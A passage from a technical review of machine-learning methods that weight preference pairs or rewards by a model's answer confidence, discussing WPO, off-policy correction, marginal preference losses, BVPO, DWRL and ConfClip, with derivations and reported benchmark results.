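When confidence is low (a gap below 5), the judge in the CAMEL system writes out a comparison and gives a second verdict. This raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 74.8% for the immediate verdict to 81.9%. Reconsidering every case raised it to 84.2%. These results suggest that relabelling a doubtful preference pair may be better than discounting it, if the developer's budget covers the extra tokens.

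None of this evidence carries over directly to answer confidence. The probability c comes from the policy, but on checkable problems a program makes the labels. If a model answers "56" to 7 × 8 with a probability of 0.05, the answer is still right and so is the label. The pair's ε is the error rate of the checker, which the policy's doubt doesn't change. (Such a pair may even be unusually useful, as a later section discusses.)

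Checkers make mistakes, and confidence weighting may increase a mislabelled pair's weight when it should reduce it. Suppose an answer key contains an error and the policy gives the true answer with a confidence of 0.97. The checker marks the answer wrong, and it contributes almost full weight to the pair. The policy's confidence would be evidence against the label here, yet it raises the pair's weight.

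The policy's confidence indicates how reliable a label is when the policy itself produces the labels, for example when training treats the policy's most common answer as correct. A low probability then suggests a weak majority and a less reliable label. The wrong-label argument therefore applies to some forms of self-training, but it doesn't support confidence weighting when an independent program has checked the answers.

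### Outputs the policy rarely writes

The third argument applies even without errors. Many preference datasets contain outputs from other models, and the policy might almost never write some of them. Learning which of two such outputs is better may do little for the outputs it does write. *WPO* (weighted preference optimization; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a weight on the DPO loss. Its models and scores are now mainly of historical interest, but it has the clearest derivation of a weight that is the product of two output probabilities.

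The derivation imagines a way of building a new dataset from the old one:

1. Pick a prompt x at random from the dataset.
2. Let the current policy write two outputs for it.
3. If the dataset happens to contain this pair, keep it with the recorded preference. Otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat without end, and run DPO on the pairs that remain.

Nobody could carry this out, because the policy would almost never reproduce a recorded pair word for word. But the result is easy to calculate. A recorded pair turns up in proportion to the probability that the policy writes both of its outputs, so DPO on the imagined dataset is the same as DPO on the real one with the weight

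w = π(y⁺ | x) × π(y⁻ | x)

This weight, which is also detached, has the same form as the product of answer confidences, with whole outputs in place of final answers.

Whole outputs are so improbable that this weight is unusable as it stands. The 2,000-token trace from the first section, at 0.8 per token, would get a weight of about e⁻⁴⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues therefore exponentiate the average log-probability per token, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.8. This makes the weight practical, but it no longer follows from the derivation. If one 500-token output averages 0.8 per token and another averages 0.7, the policy is about 10²⁹ times as likely to write the first, but the first output's weight is only 1.14 times as large.

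The weights also varied widely when the researchers computed them for outputs sampled from the policy itself, a Mistral model. The aim was to imitate training on the policy's own outputs, so these should all have had a weight of about 1. But the model was less sure on some prompts than on others, and its unsure outputs got low weights even though they were typical of it.

A step called weight alignment corrects this by dividing each token's probability by a reference value before averaging. In greedy alignment, the reference is the probability of the most likely token at that position. In sampled alignment, it is the average probability of a token drawn from the model at that position, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. The Gini confidence score listed earlier is based on this sum, so sampled alignment in effect divides a token's probability by the model's confidence.

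The table illustrates this change with two hypothetical models. One always chooses among three next tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The table gives the weight that a long output would typically get from the model that wrote it. The last column gives the AlpacaEval 2 scores that Zhou and colleagues got when they trained Mistral 7B with each kind of weight. In AlpacaEval 2, an automatic judge compares responses to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is adjusted for length.

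| Weighting | Unsure model's own output | Sure model's own output | Mistral's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 1 | 1 | 20.6% |
| Probability, no alignment | 0.41 | 0.89 | 22.0% |
| Greedy alignment | 0.68 | 0.91 | 23.0% |
| Sampled alignment | 0.89 | 0.93 | 24.4% |

Weighting by plain probability gained 1.4 points over DPO, and sampled alignment added another 2.4. The gain can't come from even weights alone, since plain DPO also weights evenly. Alignment still gives a low weight to tokens that are improbable compared with what the policy would normally write, and such tokens were common in this experiment because other models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, wrote the outputs.

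With sampled alignment, WPO also raised the win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 28.2% to 33.8%. Both models trained on the same data, about 63,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback collection. The figures are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points. When the data included the policy's own outputs alongside GPT-4 Turbo's, WPO raised the win rate from 37.9% to 42.0% for Mistral and from 44.2% to 45.8% for Llama. If the relevance argument is right, gains should be smaller on such data, because there is less mismatch to correct. Llama's gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6, but Mistral's was 4.1 points, slightly more than its 3.8 on UltraFeedback alone. Average scores on MT-bench, a second chat benchmark, barely changed with the UltraFeedback data.

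Weighting by the rejected output's probability alone worked about as well as weighting by the product of both outputs' probabilities. Weighting by the chosen output's probability alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. A plausible explanation is that the policy gains little from learning to avoid outputs it would never write, but can still gain from imitating a good output it would not have found. Weighting by answer confidence could therefore discount useful examples, since a low c⁺ may mark a good answer that the policy seldom reaches.

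### The missing denominator

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pointed out that WPO's weight isn't a proper correction for off-policy data. Let μ be the policy that generated the data. The average loss over outputs from the current policy π is a sum in which each output's loss counts in proportion to π. In a dataset from μ, each output already appears in proportion to μ. To turn one average into the other, the weight has to divide out μ:

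w = [ π(y⁺ | x) / μ(y⁺ | x) ] × [ π(y⁻ | x) / μ(y⁻ | x) ]

WPO's weight uses the current policy's probabilities (the numerators) but doesn't divide by μ's (the denominators). This is correct only if μ wrote every possible output equally often, which no useful language model does. Suppose the current policy is equally likely to write two kinds of output, but μ wrote the first kind ten times as often. The first kind is then ten times as common in the dataset, and WPO's weight doesn't correct for that.

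The imagined resampling hides this problem because it keeps only pairs already in the dataset. It correctly describes what the policy would produce among those pairs, but μ determined which pairs the dataset contains.

The full ratio is hard to use because it can be extremely large or small for long outputs. Ackermann and colleagues' own method applies the ratio to reward model training instead of DPO, and raises it to the power of 0.001. An output that the current policy is ten billion times as likely to write then counts for only about 2% more. They also penalised drift from a newer reference model, and in their summarisation tests this change alone, without the ratio, accounted for much of the improvement. Because the exponent flattens the ratio so much, the experiments provide little evidence about how well the exact correction would work.

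They also ran WPO as a baseline. In their main results, it beat DPO in three of six comparisons, all on summarisation, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. It was behind in the other three, by 0.3 points on summarisation and by 1.5 and 3.1 points on chat. These results are less favourable than their description of WPO as "a consistent improvement" over DPO despite the missing denominator. Only the comparison with the largest gain used more than one random seed.

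WPO had little to correct in this test, though. The preference pairs came from the same model that DPO and WPO then trained, so π and μ were identical at the start. The mixed results therefore don't contradict the larger gains on UltraFeedback, where other models wrote the outputs.

### The model's own uncertain outputs

When the policy generated the pairs itself, the proper ratio is exactly 1 for every pair at the start of training, however improbable the outputs were. The relevance argument then gives no reason to discount an unsure answer, because sampling already makes improbable answers less frequent. After a given trace, an answer with a probability of 0.95 is sampled 19 times as often as one with a probability of 0.05. Weighting by confidence as well counts that difference twice, so the more probable answer has 361 times as much total influence.

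WPO's alignment step reaches nearly the same result in a different way, by raising the weights of the policy's own unsure outputs towards 1. It does this because their low probability reflects the model's doubt and not a mismatch with the data. A developer who regards that doubt as noise would want to keep the low weights. WPO's best version therefore removes most of the difference in weights that confidence weighting depends on, which makes it a weaker precedent than it seems.

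The two approaches agree about some improbable answers. In the earlier example, the model gave "42" a probability of 0.95 and wrote "24" by accident. If sampled alignment is applied to these one-token answers, the squared probabilities sum to 0.905, so the aligned weight of "24" is 0.05/0.905, or about 0.055. Alignment leaves this slip with almost no influence, and the argument about chance draws also supports a low weight for its trace.

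Now suppose that, after the trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four answers. The sum of squares is 0.25, so whichever answer the model writes has an aligned weight of 1. A plain confidence weight would be 0.25. Here the argument about chance draws and the relevance argument do conflict. The answer is typical of what the policy writes after this trace, so it is fully relevant. But a single verdict on a four-way guess is weak evidence of the trace's quality.

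The Mistral experiment is the only direct comparison of the two treatments, and alignment did better by 2.4 points. The experiment used whole chat replies from other models, with no final answers for a program to check. It shows that removing the policy's general uncertainty from the weight can help on off-policy data, but it leaves open whether a four-way guess on a maths problem should get a weight of 1 or 0.25.

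## Does preference-learning theory call for this weight?

The arguments so far treat confidence as a clue to how noisy a pair is. Deriving the weight from the preference loss itself would make a stronger case. Answer confidence appears as a weight in one such derivation, but only to weight traces relative to others that lead to the same answer to the same prompt. It doesn't determine how much one preference pair should count relative to another.

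### The loss when people judge only answers

When people judge only the final answers, the DPO margin should compare the answers' probabilities summed over all traces, as the first section noted:

m = β log( π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x) )

Zhu and colleagues call the DPO loss with this margin the marginal preference loss. Written out, each probability in it is

π(a | x) = Σ_r π(r | x) · π(a | x, r)

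The marginal answer probability is the average of the answer confidence c over every trace the model might write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10,000 possible traces of 2,000 tokens, far too many to add up. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), which trains reasoning models on experts' answers, avoids the sum by learning a reward function.

Ordinary DPO uses the joint probability of the answer and the one trace that came with it. The substitution adds a term to each side of the margin:

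log( π(r, a | x) / π_ref(r, a | x) ) = log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) + log( π(r | x, a) / π_ref(r | x, a) )

Here π(r | x, a) is the probability, given the answer, that this trace produced it. The added term measures how training has changed the way the model reasons towards an answer, which people who saw only the answers did not judge. This term can easily outweigh the rest. If training makes each token of a 2,000-token trace 1% less probable, the left side falls by about 20, whereas raising the marginal answer probability from 0.4 to 0.5 adds only 0.22.

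### Where answer confidence appears

A training step on the marginal loss needs the gradient of log π(a | x). It follows from the rule ∇p = p ∇log p, which holds for any probability p:

∇log π(a | x) = ∇π(a | x) / π(a | x)

= Σ_r ∇π(r, a | x) / π(a | x)

= Σ_r [ π(r, a | x) / π(a | x) ] ∇log π(r, a | x)

The fraction in brackets is π(r | x, a), so the gradient is an average over traces, weighted by each trace's probability given the answer.

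If the answer is fixed in advance, the model can't easily sample traces in that proportion, but it can write traces from the prompt alone. Bayes' rule connects the two:

π(r | x, a) = π(r | x) · π(a | x, r) / π(a | x)

Traces r₁, …, r_n that the model writes from the prompt already appear in proportion to π(r | x). Each one therefore needs only the factor π(a | x, r) as its weight, and dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1:

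ρ_k = π(a | x, r_k) / Σ_j π(a | x, r_j)

The numerator is the model's confidence in the answer. Suppose two equally likely traces give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, respectively. Their weights are 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, so the trace that makes the answer three times as probable gets three times the influence.

The weights depend only on the ratio of the confidences, so confidences of 0.09 and 0.03 would still give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A single trace has a weight of c/c = 1, whatever its confidence c. A preference pair normally has one trace per answer, so this derivation gives it no confidence weight.

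The setting with a fixed answer does occur. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, trained models on reference answers, including whole proofs that no simple program can check. Their basic method maximises the average of log c over traces instead of the log of the average. By Jensen's inequality the average of the logs can never be the larger of the two, so raising it pushes up a lower bound on log π(a | x). Each trace earns a reward of log c, minus the average of log c over the other traces for the same prompt. For the two traces above, the rewards are +1.10 and −1.10. Confidence again ranks traces against each other within one prompt. (The part of the gradient that trains the answer itself gets equal weight after every trace.)

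When answers are long, the weights ρ_k are very sensitive to small differences in per-token log-probability. If the average log-probability per token of a 500-token answer differs by 0.02 between two traces, the confidences differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and one trace gets nearly all the weight.

### Counting confidence twice

The weight ρ_k is correct when the model writes its traces without regard to the answer. But in most preference data, the model writes a trace and then samples an answer.

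Suppose the model writes each of the same two traces 100 times, and the first leads to the answer 90 times and the second 30 times. Among the 120 outputs with that answer, the traces have shares of 75% and 25%, which are already the correct weights. If a developer also weights each output by the model's confidence in the answer, the totals become 90 × 0.9 = 81 and 30 × 0.3 = 9, and the shares become 90% and 10%. This is the same mistake the previous section described for different answers after one trace, but here it distorts the balance between traces that lead to the same answer.

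*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the general result for tasks with checkable answers. The gradient of the log-probability of success is the unweighted average of ∇log π over successful outputs. In practice, its method (MaxRL) samples N outputs and averages the gradients of the K that succeeded. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on the same theorem, and neither paper's method requires the model's confidence in its answers.

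This result also covers ordinary DPO at the start of training. If the policy generated both outputs and the judge looked only at the answers, each trace is a sample from π(r | x, a). All margins are zero at this point, so the trace-based gradient equals the marginal gradient on average. A confidence weight would bias that average towards traces that left the model more confident in its answer. As training moves the policy away from the version that generated the data, even the unweighted gradient is only approximately correct.

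In general, the correct weight divides the joint probability of trace and answer by the probability with which the trace got into the dataset.

| How the traces for answer a arose | Correct relative weight |
|---|---|
| The model wrote them from the prompt alone | π(a \| x, r) |
| The model sampled trace and answer together, and the developer kept outputs ending in a | Equal |
| A second model q wrote them after seeing the answer | π(r, a \| x) / q(r \| x, a) |

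Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, used the last of these to train robots, where the final "answer" is a physical action. Their demonstrations give the right action but no dependable reasoning. They first trained one model both to reason from the scene to an action and, when given the action, to write a trace that might explain it. For each demonstration, they used the model in the second way to generate several traces. They computed the weight in the last row for each trace, picked one at random in proportion to the weights, and trained a new model on the chosen traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with text, using a proposal distribution conditioned on a hint of the right answer.

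The most informative baseline in the robot experiments used random combinations of the same kinds of reasoning, such as plans, subtasks and lists of visible objects. On simulated tasks for a robot arm, weighted selection succeeded 79.5% of the time and random selection 76.5%. A model that always used every kind of reasoning reached 78.6%, with traces twice as long. In driving, the collision rate was 0.30% with weighted selection, 0.35% with random selection and 0.38% with full reasoning. When Ganai and colleagues added irrelevant remarks about the weather, 37% of the traces chosen by weighted selection still contained them.

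These gains are modest, but they come from a weight that matches the derivation and weights traces for one known action relative to each other. The method imitates demonstrations and has no rejected outputs, so we can't tell from these results what the same weight would do in a preference loss.

### Adding a gradient without a trace

Equal weights give the right average gradient at the start, but one trace per answer is still a very small sample. Zhu's team tackled this noise with bias-variance optimized preference optimization (BVPO). It adds a second gradient from answers that the model writes with thinking switched off, so that the trace is empty. If g_t is the ordinary gradient with traces and g_e the one with empty traces, BVPO uses

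g = α g_t + (1 − α) g_e

Sampling a different trace changes g_t but not g_e, so the variance from trace sampling falls to α² times its original value, or a quarter at α = 0.5. This reduction alone doesn't show that the gradient estimate is better, because halving g_t and adding nothing would reduce the variance just as much. The estimate should be judged by its average squared distance from the marginal gradient, which equals variance plus squared bias. The empty-trace gradient has little variance but may have a large bias, since a model can favour different answers when it doesn't reason.

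Zhu and colleagues derive the α that minimises this error:

α = [ tr(Σ_e − Σ_te) + ‖b_e‖² − b_t · b_e ] / E‖g_t − g_e‖²

Here b_t and b_e are the biases of the two gradients, Σ_e is the covariance matrix of g_e, Σ_te is the covariance between the two gradients, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, α is set to the nearer of those limits. With this α, the mixture is never worse than the better of the two gradients.

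When g_t is unbiased and the two errors are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to α = E_e / (E_t + E_e), where E_t and E_e are the mean squared errors of g_t and g_e. If E_t is 8 and E_e is 2, the best α is 0.2 and the mixture's error is 1.6, lower than either.

Nobody can compute this α for a real model, because the biases are distances from the marginal gradient, which can't be computed either. The experiments use α = 0.5. In the example, that value gives an error of 2.5, which is larger than the error from using the empty-trace gradient alone. The theory therefore shows that some mixture helps, but doesn't guarantee that α = 0.5 does.

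The experiments used three DeepSeek reasoning models. Each wrote five responses to every prompt from the UltraFeedback collection, in separate rounds with thinking on and off. A reward model scored only the final answers, and the best and worst of the five formed a pair. The table compares BVPO with DPO by win rate against versions of GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks and by average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The second column gives the variance of the outputs' log-probability with thinking on, divided by the variance with thinking off.

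| Model | Variance ratio | AlpacaEval 2, thinking on: DPO, BVPO | Arena-Hard, thinking off: DPO, BVPO | Mathematics: untrained, DPO, BVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 10.2 | 18.3%, 26.1% | 17.7%, 24.5% | 60.5%, 61.0%, 62.3% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3.7 | 6.4%, 8.6% | 7.2%, 8.0% | 44.7%, 47.8%, 48.7% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 1.2 | 48.9%, 50.6% | 61.6%, 66.8% | 74.7%, 75.2%, 76.1% |

The largest gains over DPO were 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 (5.1 after adjusting for response length) and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, both for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's headline gain of 4.0 points in mathematics is measured against the 1.5-billion-parameter model before any preference training, and DPO alone produced 3.1 of those points.

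With thinking on, the AlpacaEval 2 gain is largest for the model with the noisiest traces, as measured by the variance ratio, and smallest for the model with the least noisy traces. That fits the theory, but the comparison covers only three models, and the ratio describes log-probabilities, not gradients. BVPO also used an extra set of pairs with thinking off. Zhu's team reports no run on those pairs alone, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement, especially in the tests with thinking off.

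BVPO uses the same α for every pair, so it offers no evidence for or against a confidence weight. It does show that trace noise can be reduced without weighting pairs differently.

### Several thoughts for each response

Sampling more than one trace reduces the noise without the bias of an empty trace. It also makes the weights ρ_k useful, since there are now several traces to compare. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) builds a preference loss this way, but uses it to train a judge rather than a policy.

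The judge reads a response and writes four separate critiques, which the paper calls thoughts. After each thought, the software asks whether the response is good and reads off the probability of "Yes". The average of the four estimates p, the marginal probability of "Yes" over all thoughts. The method then assumes that people prefer the chosen response with probability p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log p as the score. The gradient of the loss is

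−[ p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻) ] · ( ∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻ )

The fraction, called the misalignment weight, is the judge's estimated probability of the wrong ranking and has the same role as σ(−m) in DPO. Each of the two gradients in the second bracket is an average over thoughts, weighted by the ρ_k derived above. The misalignment weight and the ρ_k are the two kinds of weight in dual-weighted reinforcement learning (DWRL).

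Suppose the four thoughts about the chosen response give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Then p⁺ is 0.5 and the thoughts' weights are 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. If p⁻ is 0.3, the misalignment weight is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. To train the thoughts, DWRL first subtracts the average weight of 0.25, which leaves 0.20, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.20. The judge becomes more likely to write thoughts like the first two and less likely to write ones like the last two. The signs are reversed for the rejected response. Halving every "Yes" probability for both responses would change none of these weights, so the overall level of confidence doesn't affect how much a pair counts.

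Feng and colleagues tested DWRL on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, measuring how often the judge matched the recorded preference on three kinds of data. DWRL beat every baseline in all 12 comparisons. Its largest leads over an ordinary Bradley-Terry scorer, which writes no thoughts, were 4.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.7 on following instructions and 9.1 on mathematics. Its smallest lead over the best baseline was 1.1 points. Some small differences may be chance, because the test sets had only 784 to 1,000 pairs, and two of the paper's tables give results for the same 7-billion-parameter judge that differ by up to 2.2 points.

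Removing the misalignment weight from a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge lowered its accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness and from 81.6% to 62.1% on mathematics. The paper does not report a similar test with the thoughts weighted equally. The experiment therefore shows that the weight resembling DPO's own improves accuracy, but not how much the weight based on answer confidence contributes.

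### How far one trace can mislead

A confidence weight on a pair treats c as a measure of how sure the model is of its answer. Imagine a problem with five equally likely traces. After two of them, the model gives answer A a probability of 0.98, and after the other three a probability of 0.02. The marginal answer probability is

(2 × 0.98 + 3 × 0.02) / 5 ≈ 0.40

No single trace gives a value close to this. The errors also don't balance out in a dataset, because A appears almost only after the two traces that support it. About 97% of the outputs that end in A have a confidence of 0.98.

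Now suppose each of the other three traces gives answer B a probability of 0.98. B's marginal probability is then about 0.60. A pair of outputs with answers A and B will nearly always have a product weight of 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, although the model is split 40 to 60 between them. The confidence c measures whether a given trace determines the answer, and it is often near 1 once a long trace has finished (the next section covers how often).

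*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also distinguishes a likely transcript from an answer that many lines of reasoning support. Its remedy applies at inference rather than in training. The model writes several traces, then a single answer whose tokens have support across them.

A developer can estimate the marginal probability by averaging c over several traces. In the example, c has a standard deviation of 0.47 across traces, so the average has a standard error of 0.24 over 4 traces and 0.12 over 16. A standard error of 0.05 takes about 88 traces, or 176,000 tokens at 2,000 tokens each. The same traces can be used for both answers, because the software can append either answer to any trace and compute its probability. Pang's method already generates 30 solutions per problem, enough for a standard error of 0.09 here, so the only extra computation is scoring the answers.

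Small samples are also misleading because the marginal loss needs log π(a | x), and the log of a noisy average is too low on average. For answer A, whose true probability is 0.40, the expected estimate corresponds to a probability of 0.09 with one trace, 0.28 with 4, and 0.38 with 16. Tang and colleagues found that using several traces generally improved on their single-trace objective, but they note that the part of the gradient that trains the traces tends to get noisier, because each trace's update then depends on all the others. In the driving experiments by Ganai's team, the collision rate stopped improving much at around 16 proposed traces.

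Rare answers need many more. If an answer has a marginal probability of 0.01, a batch of 16 sampled outputs will contain no example of it 85% of the time. *SERA* (2026) gives the effect on MaxRL's training. With N samples and a success probability of p, the average update is the full gradient of log p multiplied by

1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)

For N = 16, this is almost exactly 1 at p = 0.5 but 0.54 at p = 0.05. A small sample therefore already gives less weight to prompts the model rarely solves. SERA treats this as a fault and gives those prompts more samples from a fixed budget.

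### Weighting across prompts

If the marginal probabilities were known, multiplying a prompt's gradient by the marginal probability p of the right answer would change the training goal. Because p ∇log p = ∇p, training would raise the average probability of a right answer instead of the average log-probability. This is also the goal of standard reinforcement learning on checked answers.

A confidence weight across prompts therefore has a respectable objective behind it, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (MaxRL) argues for the opposite, giving more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. Compared with the standard objective, its logarithmic objective multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/p, where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 where the model succeeds half the time and 20 where it succeeds one time in 20. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement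 Learning* (2026) also describes this factor as extra weight for inputs on which success is rare. The MaxRL experiments favoured the method over standard ones on every model and task they covered, but they concern reinforcement learning, so they count against the confidence weight in preference learning only by analogy.

The product weight has a similar interpretation. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the marginal probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

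p⁺ p⁻ ( ∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻ ) = p⁻ ∇p⁺ − p⁺ ∇p⁻

If these are the only two possible answers, p⁺ + p⁻ = 1 and ∇p⁻ = −∇p⁺, so the right side is ∇p⁺. At the start of training, when σ(−m) is the same for every pair, marginal DPO with this weight therefore moves the policy in the direction that raises its accuracy fastest. This result requires exactly one pair per prompt in the dataset. If the developer keeps pairs as often as the policy produces them, the data already contains the factor p⁺p⁻, much as in WPO's imagined resampling, and applying the weight would include that factor twice.

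This theoretical weight also ranks problems differently from the product of single-trace confidences. The marginal probabilities of two answers to the same prompt can't add up to more than 1, so their product is at most 0.25, which it reaches when the model is evenly split between them. This product is 0.24 on the problem with answers A and B, and 0.05 on a problem where the model gives the right answer 95% of the time and one wrong answer the rest of the time. If every trace on both problems ends with a confidence of 0.98 in its own answer, the single-trace product is 0.96 for both. A developer who followed this derivation would therefore put the most weight on the problems where the model is most evenly split, which is close to the opposite of the aim of confidence weighting.

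## Does the answer's probability measure confidence?

That example realistically assumed that every trace ends with 0.98 confidence in its own answer. A trace usually states its conclusion before it stops, and the final answer mostly copies it. The answer's probability c is therefore saturated, meaning that it is close to 1 and barely varies between outputs, whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

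An invented problem asks how many minutes a train journey lasts if it starts at 9:40 and ends at 11:15. One trace reads: "From 9:40 to 10:40 is 60 minutes. From 10:40 to 11:15 is 35 minutes. The journey takes 95 minutes." Another has the same first sentence but gives 45 minutes in the second and 105 as the final answer. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer at the end of each trace.

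| Text so far | "95" in the right trace | "105" in the wrong trace | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| First sentence | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Second sentence | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Third sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The two traces are identical through the first sentence, at which point the model strongly favours the right answer. After one subtraction error, its confidence in the wrong answer is almost as high as in the right one.

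If every confidence in a dataset lies between 0.97 and 1, the product weights lie between 0.94 and 1. The largest weight is then about 6% above the smallest, so training is almost the same as plain DPO.

### Evidence of saturation

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured this effect in models that answer questions about images. They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model with a prompt to reason first, and a version trained to reason. They used the prediction rejection ratio to score how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones in each case, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. In the table, agreement is the share of ten sampled outputs that gave the most common answer.

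| Test | Answer probability: direct, prompted, trained | Agreement: direct, prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.43, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.68, 0.77 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 0.45, 0.12, 0.36 | 0.11, 0.43, 0.46 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.71, 0.23, 0.12 | 0.53, 0.26, 0.22 |

On MathVista, the trained model's accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 63.6% for direct answers, but its answer probability did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning made agreement more informative on every test except pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either.

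To find the cause, they masked every mention of the predicted answer in the trace and recomputed the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Much of the information was therefore lost because the trace already contained the answer. The test was harder to interpret on MathVista, where random masking made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed steps the solution needed.

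Text-only models show a related problem. Ding, Yang and Liu (2026), in *ThinkJev*, had Qwen3.5-27B choose among lettered options. They measured the letters' probabilities after different amounts of thinking, then calibrated them by dividing the model's raw scores by a fitted constant, called a temperature, which is above 1 when the raw probabilities are too extreme. The best temperature was 1.61 with no thinking and 4.07 after a full trace. With two options, a calibrated probability of 0.83 corresponds to a raw probability of 0.93 at the first temperature and 0.998 at the second.

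A developer with some labelled problems could apply the same correction, which reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between 0.017 and 0.036 at every length of thinking. But calibration doesn't guarantee a useful weight. The model was right 82.7% of the time after a full trace, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.827 would be well calibrated on average but give every pair the same weight.

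### ConfClip's alternative

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, considered the final answer's probability as a weight and rejected it because of saturation. They argue that reasoning models have often settled the answer by the time they write it, but they report no experiment with this weight. They use the probability of the whole response y instead, adjusted for its length |y| in tokens:

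s = π(y | x)^(1/|y|)

ConfClip's confidence score, s, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the same quantity as WPO's weight before alignment. ConfClip applies it to rewards in reinforcement learning, not to preference pairs. A right answer gets a reward of +s and a wrong one gets −s, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalty.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two responses to a hard problem are both wrong and earn −0.9 and −0.7, the average is −0.8, and the second response counts as better than average. Training then reinforces a wrong answer because the model was less sure of it. In a run without a safeguard, the model soon produced only wrong answers, with extremely low probabilities. ConfClip therefore raises any s below 0.8 to 0.8, which limits the effect but doesn't eliminate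 it.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models for one pass through MATH, sampling 7 responses per problem for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. They also tried the weight with GSPO, a method related to GRPO. The table gives accuracy without and with ConfClip.

| Model and algorithm | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2024, average | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 63.1%, 64.3% | 78.4%, 79.2% | 1.8%, 5.2% | 39.4%, 39.8% |
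| 7B, GRPO | 71.5%, 72.4% | 82.3%, 85.2% | 6.3%, 6.5% | 50.3%, 50.2% |
| 7B, GSPO | 71.9%, 72.7% | 84.0%, 84.9% | 4.3%, 5.4% | 50.4%, 50.7% |

Most of the gains are about a point, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The gains may also come from extra training signal rather than better credit for good reasoning. When every response in a group is right, or every one is wrong, plain GRPO has nothing to learn from, but ConfClip still updates the model using differences in confidence. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the weighting itself.

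Clipping also keeps s within a narrow range, so the product of two such weights in a DPO loss would lie between 0.64 and 1. GRPO can magnify small differences because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group, but nothing similar magnifies differences between weights on preference pairs.

### What counts as the answer?

Even without saturation, c measures the probability of a particular string, not of the answer it expresses. Suppose a trace concludes that a chance is one half, and the model then writes "1/2" with a probability of 0.55 and "0.5" with a probability of 0.44. The model gives the value a total probability of 0.99, but c is 0.55 or 0.44, depending on which string it writes. Since most other confidences are near 1, differences like this could account for much of the variation in the weights. The scheme would then mainly discount answers that can be written in several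 ways.

A strict answer format removes most of the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer. Without one, a developer can add up the probabilities of equivalent strings, or estimate the total by sampling several answers after the trace. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tests claim-conditioned probability, among other methods, on long scientific answers. This method uses a second model to sort the likely alternatives to each token into those that agree with the claim and those that contradict it, so that a change of wording need not count as doubt.

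Lettered options avoid the problem of equivalent strings, but their order can change the model's answer. Ding and colleagues found that rotating the options changed Qwen3.5-27B's top choice on 37.5% of decisions when it answered without thinking. Averaging over all rotations raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%.

For long answers, the product of the token probabilities and their geometric mean are both imperfect scores. Suppose a tool call has 200 tokens, of which 199 have a probability of 0.999 and one, the digit that sets the amount of a payment, has 0.5. The product is 0.41 and the geometric mean is 0.996. If the digit were as certain as the rest, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.999. The doubtful digit therefore halves the product but barely changes the geometric mean. However, the product also falls with length, even when every token is nearly certain. It may be better to score only the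 tokens that matter, such as the arguments of the call.

Length normalisation didn't help for the short answers in the image experiments. With prompted reasoning, the product of the token probabilities had a rejection ratio of 0.24 on OK-VQA and 0.22 on MathVista, compared with 0.18 on both for the normalised version.

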